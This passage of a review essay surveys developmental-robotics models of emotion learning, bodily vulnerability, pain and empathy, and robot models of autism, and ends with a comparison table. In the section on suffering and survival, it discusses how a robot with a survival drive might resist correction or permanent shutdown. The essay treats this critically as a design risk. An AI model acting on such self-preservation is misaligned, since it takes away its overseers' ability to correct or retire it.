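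In the 2015 article, Asada named the relation between empathy and intrinsic motivation as a key topic for future work, and asked whether such motivation should be explicit or implicit. A designer could make it explicit with a fixed empathy reward. If it is to be implicit, caring about others must somehow develop from drives that do not include it.

The dispute about infants bears on which of these is closer to human development. De Waal traces empathy to parental care, since parents affected by their offspring's needs probably left more descendants than indifferent ones. If infants already feel concern at three months, they have had little time to learn it, and evolution may have supplied much of the valuing. A roboticist who wanted to follow human development would then have to build some of it in. If Paulus and colleagues are right that concern emerges in the second year, children have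 had at least a year of care in which to learn to value others, and there is more reason to hope that a robot could learn it too.

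## Emotion learned through touch, bodily needs and pain, 2016 to 2026

A sympathetic robot would value the boy's welfare, but most of the robots described so far had little reason to value anything, including their own condition. A pleasure value determined which expression Watanabe's drawn face showed, but it could stay at −0.8 all day without any harm to the face.

Man and Damasio (2019) made this criticism in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* by asking whose goals a machine pursues. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but a machine has no stake of its own in reaching goals that its designer chose. Chie Hieida and colleagues, who built the emotion model *Deep Emotion*, made a related complaint in 2018 that hand-designed robot emotions had not got beyond simple ones such as happiness and sadness.

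Some researchers responded by letting emotion categories form during learning. Others proposed giving robots bodies that can be harmed, so that some states would be bad for the robot itself.

### Learning emotions from touch, voice and face

Takato Horii, Yukie Nagai and Asada wanted to know how infants learn to tell emotions apart. *Emotion Development and Interaction based on Multimodal Predictive Coding* (Horii, 2018) describes a model based on two assumptions. The first, called tactile dominance, is that infants sense whether something is good or bad more directly through touch than through sight or hearing. Human skin has nerves that respond to slow stroking and others that respond to harmful contact, and both send signals to brain regions involved in emotion. The second assumption is that an infant's perception starts out coarse and sharpens during the first year.

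An experimenter playing the parent acted out seven emotions in front of a camera, a microphone and a soft, skin-like touch sensor. This produced 925 examples, each with a matching face, voice and touch.

| Emotion | Voice | Touch | Value the team gave the touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Rising pitch | Stroke | Positive |
| Surprise | Loud | Touch | Zero |
| Anger | Loud | Pinch | Negative |
| Disgust | Low | Pinch | Negative |
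| Sadness | Quiet | Weak pat | Zero |
| Fear | High | Pat | Negative |
| Neutral | Neutral | Touch | Zero |

The model's building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. In its simplest form, the weight w between an input unit v and a hidden unit h changes by

Δw = η(⟨vh⟩_real − ⟨vh⟩_reconstructed)

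where the angle brackets are averages. The first term is the Hebbian rule applied to what the robot sensed. The second subtracts the same product for the network's reconstruction, so learning stops once the reconstruction is accurate.

Sight, hearing and touch each have a network of this kind, and a fourth network combines their outputs in a layer of 20 "emotion" units. During training, the model also adjusts its weights so that this layer predicts the value of the touch, without being given the names of the seven emotions.

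To model coarse perception, Horii gave each input a variance σ². An input v with weight w contributes vw/σ² to a hidden unit, so a larger variance makes it count for less. The variance starts at 1 and shrinks as the network learns. In the comparison model with mature perception, the variance is 0.1 from the start, so the same input initially counts ten times as much.

To measure how well the emotion layer separated the categories, Horii divided the variance between categories by the variance within them. In the full model, this ratio rose from 0.021 at the start to 0.039 after 5,000 steps and 0.082 after 10,000. The examples first formed positive, negative and neutral groups, which then split into more specific emotions.

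With tactile dominance but mature perception from the start, the model still grouped the examples by value, but it separated the specific emotions less clearly. Without tactile dominance, it did not form the positive and negative groups, whether or not its perception sharpened. Horii suggests that faces and voices alone were too ambiguous. For example, the joyful and angry voices were both short and loud.

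The models without tactile dominance still received tactile input from the strokes and pinches, but no signal that a stroke is good and a pinch is bad. The experiment therefore shows that a rough signal of good and bad helps finer categories to form, but not that the signal has to come from touch. Attaching the same values to the voices would presumably have helped too. The argument for using touch in particular is based on what we know about human skin.

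The data were also unusually tidy because every stroke came with a smile, whereas real parents also stroke crying infants, often with a sad face. Horii also assumed that each expression produces the same emotion in the infant as in the caregiver, so an angry caregiver who pinches the infant makes it angry. A real infant might well be frightened instead. The model cannot represent this difference between the infant's emotion and the caregiver's, which it would need to do for emotional empathy.

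In 2016, Horii, Nagai and Asada published a related model that could handle missing information. Given a voice but no view of the face, the model generates a face that would fit the voice and uses it to revise its estimate of the emotion. It keeps the revision only if the new combination is more typical of what it has learned. A robot could use this to interpret the boy's sobs while his hands cover his face.

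These models learn to recognise emotions, but nothing that happens to the robot is good or bad for it. For example, the experimenters labelled pinching as negative, but it was no worse for the robot than stroking.

### Deep Emotion

Hieida, Horii and Takayuki Nagai simulated an infant that had to maintain its energy. The infant was a computer-drawn face that could move its eyelids, eyebrows, mouth and the corners of its mouth, and each movement used energy. Closing its eyes restored energy, as sleep would. Looking sad also restored energy, because the designers assumed that a sad infant gets milk.

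The first of the model's three layers reacts quickly to what the infant sees. Hieida and colleagues trained it on 4,045 photographs, each in six variants, that adults had rated for pleasantness and arousal. It responded to smiling faces with high pleasure and to angry faces with low pleasure and high arousal. The researchers describe this as emotional contagion. Because the layer learned from adults' ratings, it was reproducing adults' reactions.

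The second layer corrects these reactions from memory. If one kind of picture usually comes just before something more pleasant, the infant begins to react to it more positively. The third layer predicts the next picture and the infant's next feeling, and learns by reinforcement which expression to make. Its reward is

R = C − |m − a|²

Here C is a constant, a is the infant's current feeling (a pair of pleasure and arousal values that also reflects its fatigue), and m is its mood. The mood is halfway between the midpoint of the scale and the infant's recent average feeling. The infant therefore does best when its feelings do not change abruptly.

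Suppose both axes run from −1 to 1. If the infant has been neutral and suddenly jumps to (0.6, 0.4), its loss is 0.52. If it stays there, its mood moves to (0.3, 0.2) and the loss falls to 0.13. An infant that stays at (−0.6, 0.4) also has a loss of 0.13, so the infant has a reason to be calm but no reason to prefer steady delight to steady misery.

The infant's mother was a program that used fixed rules to classify the infant's expression as pleasure, anger, sadness or neutral, then showed it a photograph of a woman with the same expression. In a harder version, the infant sometimes saw an unrelated photograph instead, such as one of a snake. The infant could not control these photographs, but it could close its eyes.

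Hieida and colleagues then examined a middle layer of the network that chooses the expressions. During training, the moments when the infant looked pleased, angry, sad or neutral formed separate clusters in this layer, but not in the infant's values of pleasure and arousal. In a 2021 article, also called *Deep Emotion*, Hieida reports that pleasure separated first, and anger and sadness separated later. This resembles the order the psychologist Katharine Bridges described in infants in 1932, in which distress separates from delight and then divides further.

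I don't think the clusters are strong evidence that the infant developed emotions. The network uses this layer to choose an expression, and the team sorted the layer's activity by the expression it chose, so some separation was bound to appear. The designers had also defined the four categories in the mother's rules.

When the infant saw only its mother's face, it rarely looked angry. When it also saw unrelated photographs that it could not control, anger became more common, sadness separated more clearly from neutral, and its average reward fell from 38.7 to 32.4. Adding the memory layer raised the reward to 35.2 and reduced the average moment-to-moment change in the infant's pleasure from 0.21 to 0.16. Hieida and colleagues suggest that an infant may need some events outside its control to develop a rich set of emotions.

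The trained infant smiled a lot, which made the mother smile back. Hieida and colleagues say this looks like an altruistic attempt to cheer her up, but they conclude that the infant had learned to smile to see a picture it preferred. The mother had no feelings to improve. They acknowledge that the model has no representation of another person and would need a self-other distinction for higher social emotions.

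### A body that can come to harm

Man and Damasio start from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its body within the range it needs to survive. They regard feelings as a mental expression of how well that process is working. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire something equivalent to feelings, and with it a reason to care about what it does.

They want to build such machines from soft materials. Engineers have made electronic skin that detects where it has been damaged, and circuits that repair themselves. WAMOEBA measured only a few aspects of its own condition, whereas a soft body could detect a cut or a squeeze in many places.

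Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that vulnerability could help to prevent antisocial robots. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues describe what such vulnerability would require. First, the world must be able to change the robot's sensors, its motors and the program that selects its actions. In most simulations, an agent can lose points but its sensors never get worse. Second, the robot must be mortal, meaning that it can enter states from which it cannot recover. When a simulated agent "dies", the program usually resets it.

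The paper also suggests ways to simulate vulnerability. A designer could make an agent's vision blur as its energy runs down, weaken a joint each time the agent overloads it, or erase some of its memories. Such damage can compound, because an agent that sees badly is more likely to miss its next chance to restore its energy.

Asada concentrated on pain. In the 2018 version of Asada's proposal, a robot with a nervous system for pain first learns to feel other people's pain through mirror neurons. It then develops empathy and a basic morality, and becomes a being towards which people have moral duties. The last step, which the 2019 version omits, is laws for such robots.

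In humans, some brain regions process where an injury is, how intense the pain is and what it feels like, while others process how unpleasant it is and how strongly it moves us to act. Touch can also dampen pain, which is why people rub a bruise, and Asada wants to include this effect in the robot.

As a first step, Asada's group built a soft touch sensor from a small silicone cylinder mounted above four flat coils. The cylinder contains a disc with iron particles. Pressing the silicone moves the disc and changes the coils' electrical properties, from which the sensor calculates the force in three directions. The team rubbed the sensor with a finger and hit it with a hammer. The hammer produced a much sharper peak, which distinguished the hit from the rub.

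This shows that a robot could detect potentially harmful contact. It covers only part of the first kind of information, since nothing felt the signal from the hammer as unpleasant. Asada lists connecting the two kinds as future work, and that connection matters most for empathy. Asada cites a 2004 study by Tania Singer and colleagues, which found that empathy for another's pain involves the affective components of pain but not the sensory ones.

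### From one's own pain to another's

A robot that can feel pain has a reason to protect itself, but it needs another mechanism to care about someone else's pain, such as the boy's scraped knee. Each of these proposals adds a different one.

Asada adds mirror neurons and memory. The robot stores each painful experience and its cause. When it sees someone else in a painful situation, it shares the pain, recalls a similar experience of its own, and uses that memory to reduce the other's pain.

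The robot could use its memory to decide what to do. If rubbing eased its own pain after a blow, it might try rubbing the boy's knee, which helps with a bump but not with a graze. There is some evidence that personal experience matters for recognising pain. Horii cites a study of people born unable to feel pain, who tended to underrate how painful other people's situations were. But a robot that recognised and shared the boy's pain might still not want to relieve it, and could turn away. Asada's final step, in which the robot acts to reduce the other's pain, assumes the concern that the proposal is supposed to explain.

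Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over its own future. If its actions have completely predictable effects, empowerment is

E = log₂ N

where N is the number of different outcomes it can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places has 3 bits of empowerment. If damage to a wheel leaves it only two, it has 1 bit, and if it is destroyed, it has none. A robot that wants to survive in an unpredictable world should try to keep its options open.

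Other agents affect those options. A partner can open a door, share a battery or warn of a hole in the floor, so a robot that plans ahead has reason to keep its partners able to act. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it makes care depend on usefulness, and the boy in the playground has nothing to offer the robot. A scraped knee also barely reduces what he can do, so a robot that monitored his empowerment would detect little wrong even though he was crying.

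Christov-Moore and colleagues give another reason, besides usefulness, why a robot might look after others. They argue that a vulnerable robot doesn't fully control even its own body, so it has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It may therefore come to treat others who reliably coordinate with it as part of itself, and look after them. They call this a "slippery slope" towards caring for others.

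The proposal might describe long-standing partners quite well. It works less well for strangers, and worst for people in distress, who are often unpredictable. It also blurs the self-other distinction on which emotional empathy depends. If the robot treats the boy as an extension of itself, it may do for him what it would want for itself, such as plugging him into a charger. (More realistically, it might keep him away from the climbing frame because falls damage motors.)

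As support, they describe a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. The agent's goal was to experience as wide a variety of actions and states as possible. Because the researchers had included the pet's states in what the agent represented, the pet's movements could add to that variety. The goal didn't mention helping the pet, but the agent's helpful behavior depended largely on the researchers' decision to include the pet's states.

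The third mechanism they discuss is direct coupling, in which another's distress upsets the robot's own balance. In a relevant experiment, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents that had to keep up their energy. The agents reliably shared food only when a partner's need counted as part of their own, not when they merely saw that need.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in favour of their view, and it does support coupling. But it counts against the stronger idea that vulnerability alone leads to care, because the agents that did not share also had bodily needs, and they let their partners starve. Vulnerability may still be useful, because it gives an agent a welfare of its own to which a designer can tie someone else's, as the designers did in this experiment.

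Giving agents longer lives, less predictable surroundings or partners that can return favours might make a difference. The empowerment argument depends on all three, and in the simplest version of Yoshida and Man's experiment the passive partner could do nothing for the agent with the food. An experiment could give these agents a partner that is useful at first and later becomes helpless. If they kept feeding it without any coupling, that would be much better evidence that they had come to care.

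### Suffering and survival

Lim and Yalçin discuss whether anyone should build a robot that really feels, starting with a reason in favour. Among humans, showing an emotion one does not have can be manipulative, and the theorist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines that fake emotions. If a robot tells the boy that it is sorry, he might reasonably ask whether it really feels sorry.

Lim and Yalçin first object that a robot can be sorry in this sense only if it can feel bad. Building such a robot might then amount to inflicting pain on it, and they ask whether this is necessary and whether the benefits could justify it.

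Robots may not need to feel anything to behave usefully. Yoshida and Man's agents shared food because of a number that stood for energy, and there is little reason to think that they suffered. Asada's sensor can distinguish a hammer from a finger, and we don't have to assume that it feels pain to explain this. A household robot could probably avoid damage and fetch help for a crying child in the same way.

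This reply does not help people who want authentic empathy, because they want the robot to feel. Robots can share experience, so perhaps only one would have to go through the painful lessons. That would reduce the number of injuries, but if the other robots could feel, they might also suffer whenever they recalled the lessons. Asada accepts that a robot capable of moral behaviour may have a right to moral treatment in return, which would be a reason to stop hurting it if his plan succeeded.

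There is no agreed test for feeling in a machine, so a builder could cause suffering unintentionally, or give up a useful design for fear of suffering that does not exist. I think this uncertainty favours the mildest signals that work. If a small, brief drop in an internal state is enough to make a robot protect its arm, a designer has no good reason to make the drop larger or longer.

Lim and Yalçin's second objection is that a robot that tries to reduce its own pain could endanger people. Such a robot has something like a survival instinct and may try to eliminate whatever causes the pain. If it shares people's distress, the cause could be the people who come to it for empathy.

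Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a robot with a drive to survive might resist correction or being switched off. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect a mortal robot to be cautious about anything irreversible, because it would have learned that some damage cannot be repaired.

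Caution about irreversible actions would be valuable in a powerful machine, but it also gives a robot a reason to resist permanent shutdown, which is irreversible. A designer could try to make shutdown more like sleep, from which the robot expects to wake, but this would not help when people want to retire it for good. Shared priorities don't necessarily prevent conflict either, since humans share the experience of hunger and mortality and still fight each other over food.

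## Robot models of autism and atypical empathy, 2006 to 2026

A model of development should explain some of the differences in how children develop. If a robot learns to follow people's gaze because it receives a reward for looking at faces, a robot that receives a smaller reward should learn this later or not at all. Researchers can then compare the second robot with autistic children, who often share attention with others less than most children do.

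As with other robot models, a robot can behave like an autistic child even if the change that produced its behavior does not occur in autistic children. The evidence is stronger if one change produces several effects that also occur together in people, or if it leads to a new prediction that researchers can test.

### Smith's four imbalances

Asada took up a proposal by the empathy researcher Adam Smith, who treats emotional and cognitive empathy as separate but complementary systems, so a person could have a lot of one and little of the other. Smith predicted four imbalances and linked each to part of a diagnosis. The last column applies them to the boy with the scraped knee, who is more embarrassed than hurt.

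| Emotional empathy | Cognitive empathy | Linked to part of | Reaction to the boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Autism | Shares his distress but cannot work out what it is about |
| Low | High | Antisocial personality disorder | Works out that he is embarrassed but shares none of it |
| Low | Low | Schizoid personality disorder | Hardly reacts |
| High | High | Williams syndrome | Shares his distress and works out that he is embarrassed |

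Asada suggested using this to design a control module that adjusts emotional sensitivity and cognitive ability. The fraction k in the simple contagion rule could control emotional sensitivity. Controlling cognitive ability would require a working model of perspective-taking, and Asada had only partial ones.

Asada's article does not describe a finished module, and none of the models below has both controls. Asada assumes that the robot can already tell self from other and has some control over its emotions. The module would therefore show how people differ once they have these abilities, but it would explain little about how the differences develop, because a designer would produce the four types by setting the two controls. In a developmental model, researchers have to change something simpler and earlier and observe what develops from it.

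### Faces that hold little interest

Triesch, Jasso and Deák (2007), in *Emergence of Mirror Neurons in a Model of Gaze Following*, modelled gaze following with a simulated infant. It sat 40 centimetres from a caregiver, with about four objects around them. The objects had an average saliency, a measure of how eye-catching they were, of 1, and the caregiver's face had a saliency of 2. Every half-second, the infant chose one of 64 places to look, and its reward was the saliency of what it found there. It gradually lost interest in anything it kept looking at.

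The caregiver looked at whatever was most salient to her, so the infant could find something interesting by following her gaze. The infant received no reward for following her gaze, but it learned to do so by reinforcement over 900,000 steps, or 125 hours of simulated time.

Triesch and colleagues then made the caregiver's face less salient and, in the extreme case, unpleasant to look at. They cite studies in which autistic children took less interest in faces, and some found eye contact aversive. To test the infant, they had the caregiver turn 80 degrees to one side in a room without objects, and recorded whether the infant turned the same way within six seconds. With a less salient face, gaze following developed slowly or not at all. Delaying the infant's shifts of attention by up to three steps also weakened the connections it needed for gaze following, though less severely. The group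 had found much the same with a simpler model in 2006.

The infant has to look at the caregiver before it can learn anything from her gaze. It could in principle look at her in order to find objects, but its discount factor γ is only 0.2, so an object worth 2 at the next step adds just 0.4 to the value of looking at her now. Her face therefore has to be rewarding in itself. An infant that gave future rewards more weight might learn to follow gaze even if it found faces unrewarding.

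Some units in the network behaved like mirror neurons, responding both when the infant shifted its gaze and when it saw the caregiver shift hers. When the caregiver's face was dull, the connections behind this response stayed weak. Other researchers had linked autism to differences in the mirror neuron system. In this model, looking at faces less causes such a difference, so finding one in an autistic adult would not show that it came before the reduced looking.

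### Expectations and sensations

In 2012, Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed that autistic people rely less on prior expectations when they interpret what they sense. van Boxtel and Lu (2013), in *A predictive coding perspective on autism spectrum disorders*, objected that this explains why perception differs but not how the brain produces the difference. Other theorists suggested that the brain underestimates how noisy its senses are, and so takes every small surprise seriously. (Nagai's version, an unusual tolerance for prediction error, belongs to the same family.)

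A robot needs a definite mechanism. In the networks that several of these groups use, the robot predicts both the next sensation and how noisy it will be. If x is what the robot senses, y is what it predicted and v is the variance it expects from noise, it learns by reducing

L = ½ ln(2πv) + (x − y)²/(2v)

The second term is the prediction error, which counts for less when v is large. For example, if a friend's voice wavers on the telephone, the listener can ignore it on a bad line, where v is large, but on a good line, where v is small, the friend may be close to tears. The first term grows with v, which keeps the network from treating every error as noise.

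### A robot that plays ball

At Waseda University, Hayato Idei worked with Yuichi Yamashita, Jun Tani and with Tetsuya Ogata, who had helped build WAMOEBA. In *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision*, Idei, Murata and colleagues (2018) taught a Nao robot four patterns of play. It could return a ball on its left, return one on its right, roll the ball in front of itself, or move its arms up and down while the experimenter played alone. Two units in its network represented which pattern it was doing, which the team called its intention. After training, only these units could change. When the experimenter switched patterns, the prediction error rose, and the robot adjusted its intention until its predictions fitted again.

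The team then multiplied v, the robot's estimate of noise, by e^K. With K = 8, v becomes nearly 3,000 times larger, so the robot treats almost everything as noise. With K = −8, v shrinks towards a small minimum, and the robot treats tiny errors as important.

The unaltered robot switched sides when the experimenter did. With K = 8, the robot's intention barely changed after the experimenter switched, and it froze in one posture. With K = −8, its intention fluctuated and then stuck at a wrong value, while its arms repeated a movement it had never learned. Both altered robots could still play properly when the situation happened to suit them.

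The team ran 120 trials at each of five values of K, starting the robot with the wrong intention. Freezing, unlearned movements and inappropriate learned movements were significantly more common at −8, −4, 4 and 8 than at 0. Positive and negative values of K therefore produced similar rigidity, but the error signals inside the network were tiny in one case and huge in the other.

The experiment also bears on a theory from Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues, who had suggested that autistic people repeat actions to make an unpredictable world more predictable. Repetition did not reduce prediction errors in the robot with K = −8. They remained as large as before it got stuck, or grew larger. Idei and colleagues think that the robot had settled on a poor solution. They add that it saw only the ball and not its own arms, so it could not make what it saw more predictable just by moving.

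The main weakness is that the change came after training, so it resembles a sudden change in an adult brain more than a difference present from early childhood. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders*, a review of the area, also stressed the need to simulate development.

### Changing the network before it learns

In *Homogeneous Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability Induces Overfitting to Sensory Noise*, Idei, Murata and colleagues (2020) altered their neural networks before training them. They used a variance, k, to set how much the neurons differed in how easily they were excited. A value of 10 is close to the spread found in the cortex, while 0.1 makes the neurons nearly alike. Eight networks at each setting learned to return a ball on the left or right, and each then played six games with an experimenter.

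Robots with nearly identical neurons (k = 0.1 or 1) failed more often than those with k = 10 or 100 to return the ball and to adapt when it changed sides. They had all learned the movements, since they could reproduce them without a ball, but they had also learned the random noise in the training examples, a fault called overfitting. They made smaller errors than the other robots on the training examples but larger errors on new ones. They also underestimated the noise, jittered as they moved, and developed overly strong connections.

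These results may help explain why many autistic people find change difficult, even though the theory implies that a robot giving great weight to every small error should change its intentions easily. In the overfitted networks, each behaviour occupied a small, sharply bounded region of the intention units, and the robot tended to stay there even when its errors were large. The model also links inflexibility, clumsiness and trouble with new situations to one early change, which makes it more convincing than a model of rigidity alone, although none of these traits is unique to autism.

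Philippsen and Nagai (2020), in *Deficits in Prediction Ability Trigger Asymmetries in Behavior and Internal Representation*, used no robot at all. Their networks learned to draw four ellipses and four figures of eight. During training, a parameter χ set how much the network relied on what it saw:

x′ = χx + (1 − χ)y + noise

Here x is the pen's actual position, y is the predicted position, and x′ is the value the network uses. Ignoring noise, if y is 0.2 and x is 0.6, then x′ is 0.6 with χ = 1, 0.36 with χ = 0.4 and 0.24 with χ = 0.1. The network also learns from x′, so with χ = 0.1 the error it learns from is only a tenth of the real error.

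Philippsen and Nagai trained ten networks at each of ten values of χ. They looked at the drawings and at how well each network internally distinguished shapes in different positions. In a second experiment, they left one shape out of training and tested the networks on it.

| χ | Learned shapes | Internal organisation | New shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drawn less well | Unstable | Larger errors |
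| 0.4 | Drawn well | Best of all settings | Smaller errors |
| 1 | Drawn well | Shapes overlap | Larger errors |

The network with χ = 1 appears normal until it is given a new shape. Philippsen and Nagai speculate that autism may lie at both ends of this range, with typical development in the middle. One end might include people who draw with unusual realism, and the other might include children who struggle to learn handwriting. Across individual networks, internal organisation correlated only weakly with success on the new shape (r = 0.13, not significant). *Simulating Developmental and Individual Differences of Drawing Behavior in Children* later applied a version of the model to children's drawings.

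They also varied Idei's parameter K, this time during training. The networks drew well at every setting from −8 to 8, so a network that has always misjudged noise can apparently learn to compensate. Networks that underestimated noise did better on the new shape, whereas Idei's overfitted robots underestimated noise and did worse in new situations. The tasks differed, and in Idei's robots the underestimate arose from learning rather than being imposed by the team. But together the two studies suggest that underestimating noise is not enough to explain trouble with new situations.

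### Does the evidence from people fit?

The brain-imaging study *Neural correlates of hierarchical predictive processes in autistic adults* found that autistic adults learned expectations, which influenced what they perceived. This counts against the idea that autistic people have weak priors. The autistic adults' brains may even have encoded some predictions more strongly than other adults' brains did.

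The proposal that autism lies at both ends can fit this finding, but it could also have fit the opposite one. It needs a way to tell in advance which end a person is at. *Sensory Reactivity in Autism*, a review from 2026, describes extraordinary variability in brain measurements, with raised and reduced values that cancel out when researchers average them. Two opposite groups would produce this pattern, but so would many unrelated causes.

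Some people are oversensitive to certain sensations and hardly notice others, which a single fixed χ cannot explain. Idei, Murata and colleagues (2021) disrupted connections inside a robot's network so that it learned differently, and concluded that this could account for over- and under-reactions in the same person.

Another possibility is that people adjust the balance between expectations and sensations to suit the situation, and that autistic people adjust it more slowly or tend towards extremes. *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026) describes a robot that switches between relying more and less on expectations, depending on how well it has recently reconstructed what it senses. The designers defined the settings in advance and did not present the robot as a model of autism, but researchers could slow its switching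 to see whether it becomes rigid in the way Idei's robots did.

### Many changes, similar behaviour

Modellers have produced autism-like behaviour by making a model overestimate or underestimate noise, by making its neurons too alike, and by disrupting its connections. *Simulating developmental diversity* adds another possible cause, the amount of randomness in neural activity. *Cognitive Modelling Aspects of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2025) uses a self-organising map, the kind of network that sorted faces for Watanabe's drawn face. In this model, the neighbourhood of units that learn from each example shrinks too early. According to the theory behind the model, such a map picks up fine differences but generalises poorly.

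Similar changes to a robot's network can stand for different conditions. In *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, Yamashita and Tani added noise to the connections between the levels of a robot's network. A mild disturbance left its behaviour outwardly normal, while other settings led to frozen postures and repetitive movements. They presented this as a model of schizophrenia, but Idei's later study of disrupted connections was about autism and related conditions. The difference in timing might justify the different diagnoses, since Idei's disruption affected learning, but a frozen posture alone does not identify the condition being modelled.

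Idei and colleagues treat the overlap as a finding. If people can show the same rigidity for opposite reasons, clinicians who classify them by behaviour alone will mix them up, but measurements of error signals in the brain might separate them. This is a good reply because it gives researchers something to look for. *Interaction between Functional Connectivity and Neural Excitability in Autism* took a step in this direction by checking whether relationships found in a network also held between brain scans and autism diagnoses.

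### Learning postures from autistic children

The Cergy researchers and their colleagues in Paris varied the robot's partners rather than the robot itself. In *Learning of social signatures through imitation game* (Boucenna, Anzalone and colleagues, 2014), a robot played the same imitation game as the Cergy head, but with postures instead of facial expressions. Its partners were adults, typically developing children and autistic children.

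The robot learned most easily from adults and least easily from autistic children. It also needed more artificial neurons to learn from the autistic children, which suggests that it encountered more varied views and movements. But when it began with them, what it learned carried over better to the other groups. This resembles the familiar practice of training a network on more varied examples to reduce overfitting.

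In a follow-up, *Robots Learn to Recognize Individuals from Imitative Encounters with People and Avatars* (2016), Boucenna, Cohen and colleagues gave the robot a way to detect novelty. After the robot and a person had imitated each other, it could recognise that person at a later meeting.

These experiments measured the robot's difficulty, and they do not show that autistic children lack empathy, or even that they cannot imitate. The robot's method works best when a partner copies it promptly and exactly, but a child may move differently because of coordination, attention or a lack of interest in the game.

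### Where empathy comes in

Most of these models concern looking, moving or drawing. The closest to empathy are those that recognise facial expressions. Takahashi, Murata and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network modeling of altered facial expression recognition in autism spectrum disorders*, trained networks to predict how faces change in films, and used them to study how recognition might differ in autism. The later brain-scan study used a similar network, which received no emotion labels, and looked for clusters that matched the emotions. A network that can't tell anger from disgust fails at recognition. It has no feelings to share and nobody to comfort, so its failures are not evidence of whether an autistic person shares feelings or comforts others.

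Autistic people do not simply lack empathy, and in Smith's scheme they have high emotional empathy. Some difficulties that others attribute to autism may instead come from alexithymia, trouble identifying and describing one's own feelings. Alexithymia is much more common among autistic people, but many do not have it. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that weaker brain responses to another person's pain were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself.

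Alexithymia matters for robots that learn about others' feelings by using their own state as the label. Watanabe's drawn face had exact values for its pleasure and arousal, so it could not have alexithymia. But suppose it confused its pleased and upset states in three episodes out of ten, while its caregiver still mirrored it correctly nine times out of ten. A smile would then evoke a pleasure of 0.26 instead of 0.64, and an arousal of 0.47 instead of 0.42, even though the robot's vision, its balance of expectations and sensations, and its caregiver had not changed. A model that changed only χ or K would not capture this effect.

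Another criticism is that the ball game treats misunderstanding as the robot's failure alone. The experimenter decides what to play, and the robot fails if it does not adapt. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton described the "double empathy problem", in which people who experience the world very differently find it hard to understand each other. Under this account, non-autistic people misread autistic people as well as the other way round.

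Modellers could test Milton's idea with existing tools by training some networks with χ = 0.4 and others with χ = 1, letting them play in pairs, and comparing how well each predicts its partner. The difficulty would lie mainly in the χ = 1 networks if they predicted every partner badly, but in the mismatch if they predicted each other well and only mixed pairs predicted badly. I think this would be more informative than finding another way to make a single robot freeze.

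Nagai's recent work has moved somewhat closer to this view. Since about 2012, she has worked with Shinichiro Kumagaya and Satsuki Ayaya, who lead research in which people with a disability or illness study themselves. Ayaya is autistic. In an interview for the University of Tokyo's *AI to understand and support people with disabilities* (2021), Nagai describes disability as something that arises between a person and an environment, and wonders whether autistic people are really disabled or have a different way of doing things. She also says many autistic people have trouble knowing their own emotional state, and that this may come before their difficulties with other people.

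Nagai's group asks autistic people what they experience and looks for the triggers. Noisy or crowded places, for example, can fill a person's vision with flickering dots. The group recreates such effects in a headset. Some parents of children with developmental disorders have cried with relief after trying it, because they felt they understood their child a little better.

The approach also suggests changing a learner's surroundings before trying to change the learner. Philippsen and Nagai cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which autistic people became inflexible after repetitive training. When the researchers repeated stimuli less often, both autistic and non-autistic participants coped better with new ones.

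## What the robots achieved and how their empathy was judged

Developmental roboticists have no standard test of empathy, so each group judged its robot in its own way. The table compares the main systems by whether they recognised what someone felt, shared it, or acted for that person's good. It also includes, for comparison, two systems whose designers programmed the empathy by hand. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) studied iCat, a cat-like robot that played chess with children. *Evaluating Levels of Emotional Contagion with an Embodied Conversational Agent* (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019) studied a virtual character that listened to people's stories.

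| System | What it learned | Built in | Robot or simulation; people | Control | Measure | Meaning reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kismet | Nothing | Drives, releasers, expressions | Robot head; 5 women | None | Whether speakers got their tone across | Recognising |
| Infomax robot | Whether someone is responding | Time windows, reward for certainty | Robot and simulation; informal demonstrations | None | Match with one infant's timing | None |
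| Watanabe's drawn face | Which face goes with which state | Internal state, expressions | Face on a screen; one caregiver | None reported | Reaction to the caregiver's face | Sharing (contagion) |
| Cergy head | Which face goes with which state | Five states and their expressions | Robot head; 10 people, later 18 | Guessing | Accuracy | Recognising |
| MEI | Which voice goes with which bodily condition | Flourishing and distress | Robot; caregivers | Guessing; scolding or sympathetic caregiver | Accuracy; how it expressed distress | Recognising |
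| Relatedness infant | When to act | Relatedness, stress, expectation | Figure on a screen; one experimenter | Five simulated parents | Likeness to the still-face effect | Sharing (contagion) |
| "Needy" robots | Objects around them | Calling for comfort | Aibo and Nao; 21 museum visitors | "Independent" version | Ratings, gestures, exploration | None |
| Blurred-vision robot | Which of its gestures match a person's | Gestures, blur | Humanoid; recorded gestures | Sharp vision from the start | Strength of correct links | None |
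| Baraglia's helper | Which movement follows which | Acting on prediction error | iCub; 5 people | An action it had found useless | Share of actions completed | None |
| Horii's touch model | Emotion categories | Value of each touch | Simulation; one experimenter's recordings | No touch values; mature perception | Separation of categories | Recognising |
| *Deep Emotion* infant | Which expression to make | Energy needs, the mother's rules | Simulation; nobody | No memory layer | Clusters, reward | Sharing (contagion) |
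| Food-sharing agents | Sharing food | Partner's need counts as their own | Simulation; nobody | Seeing the need only | Food shared | Acting for the other |
| iCat | Which support to offer a child | Emotion detector, expressions, phrases | Robot; 16 children | None | Questionnaires, interviews | Recognising; acting, by a written rule |
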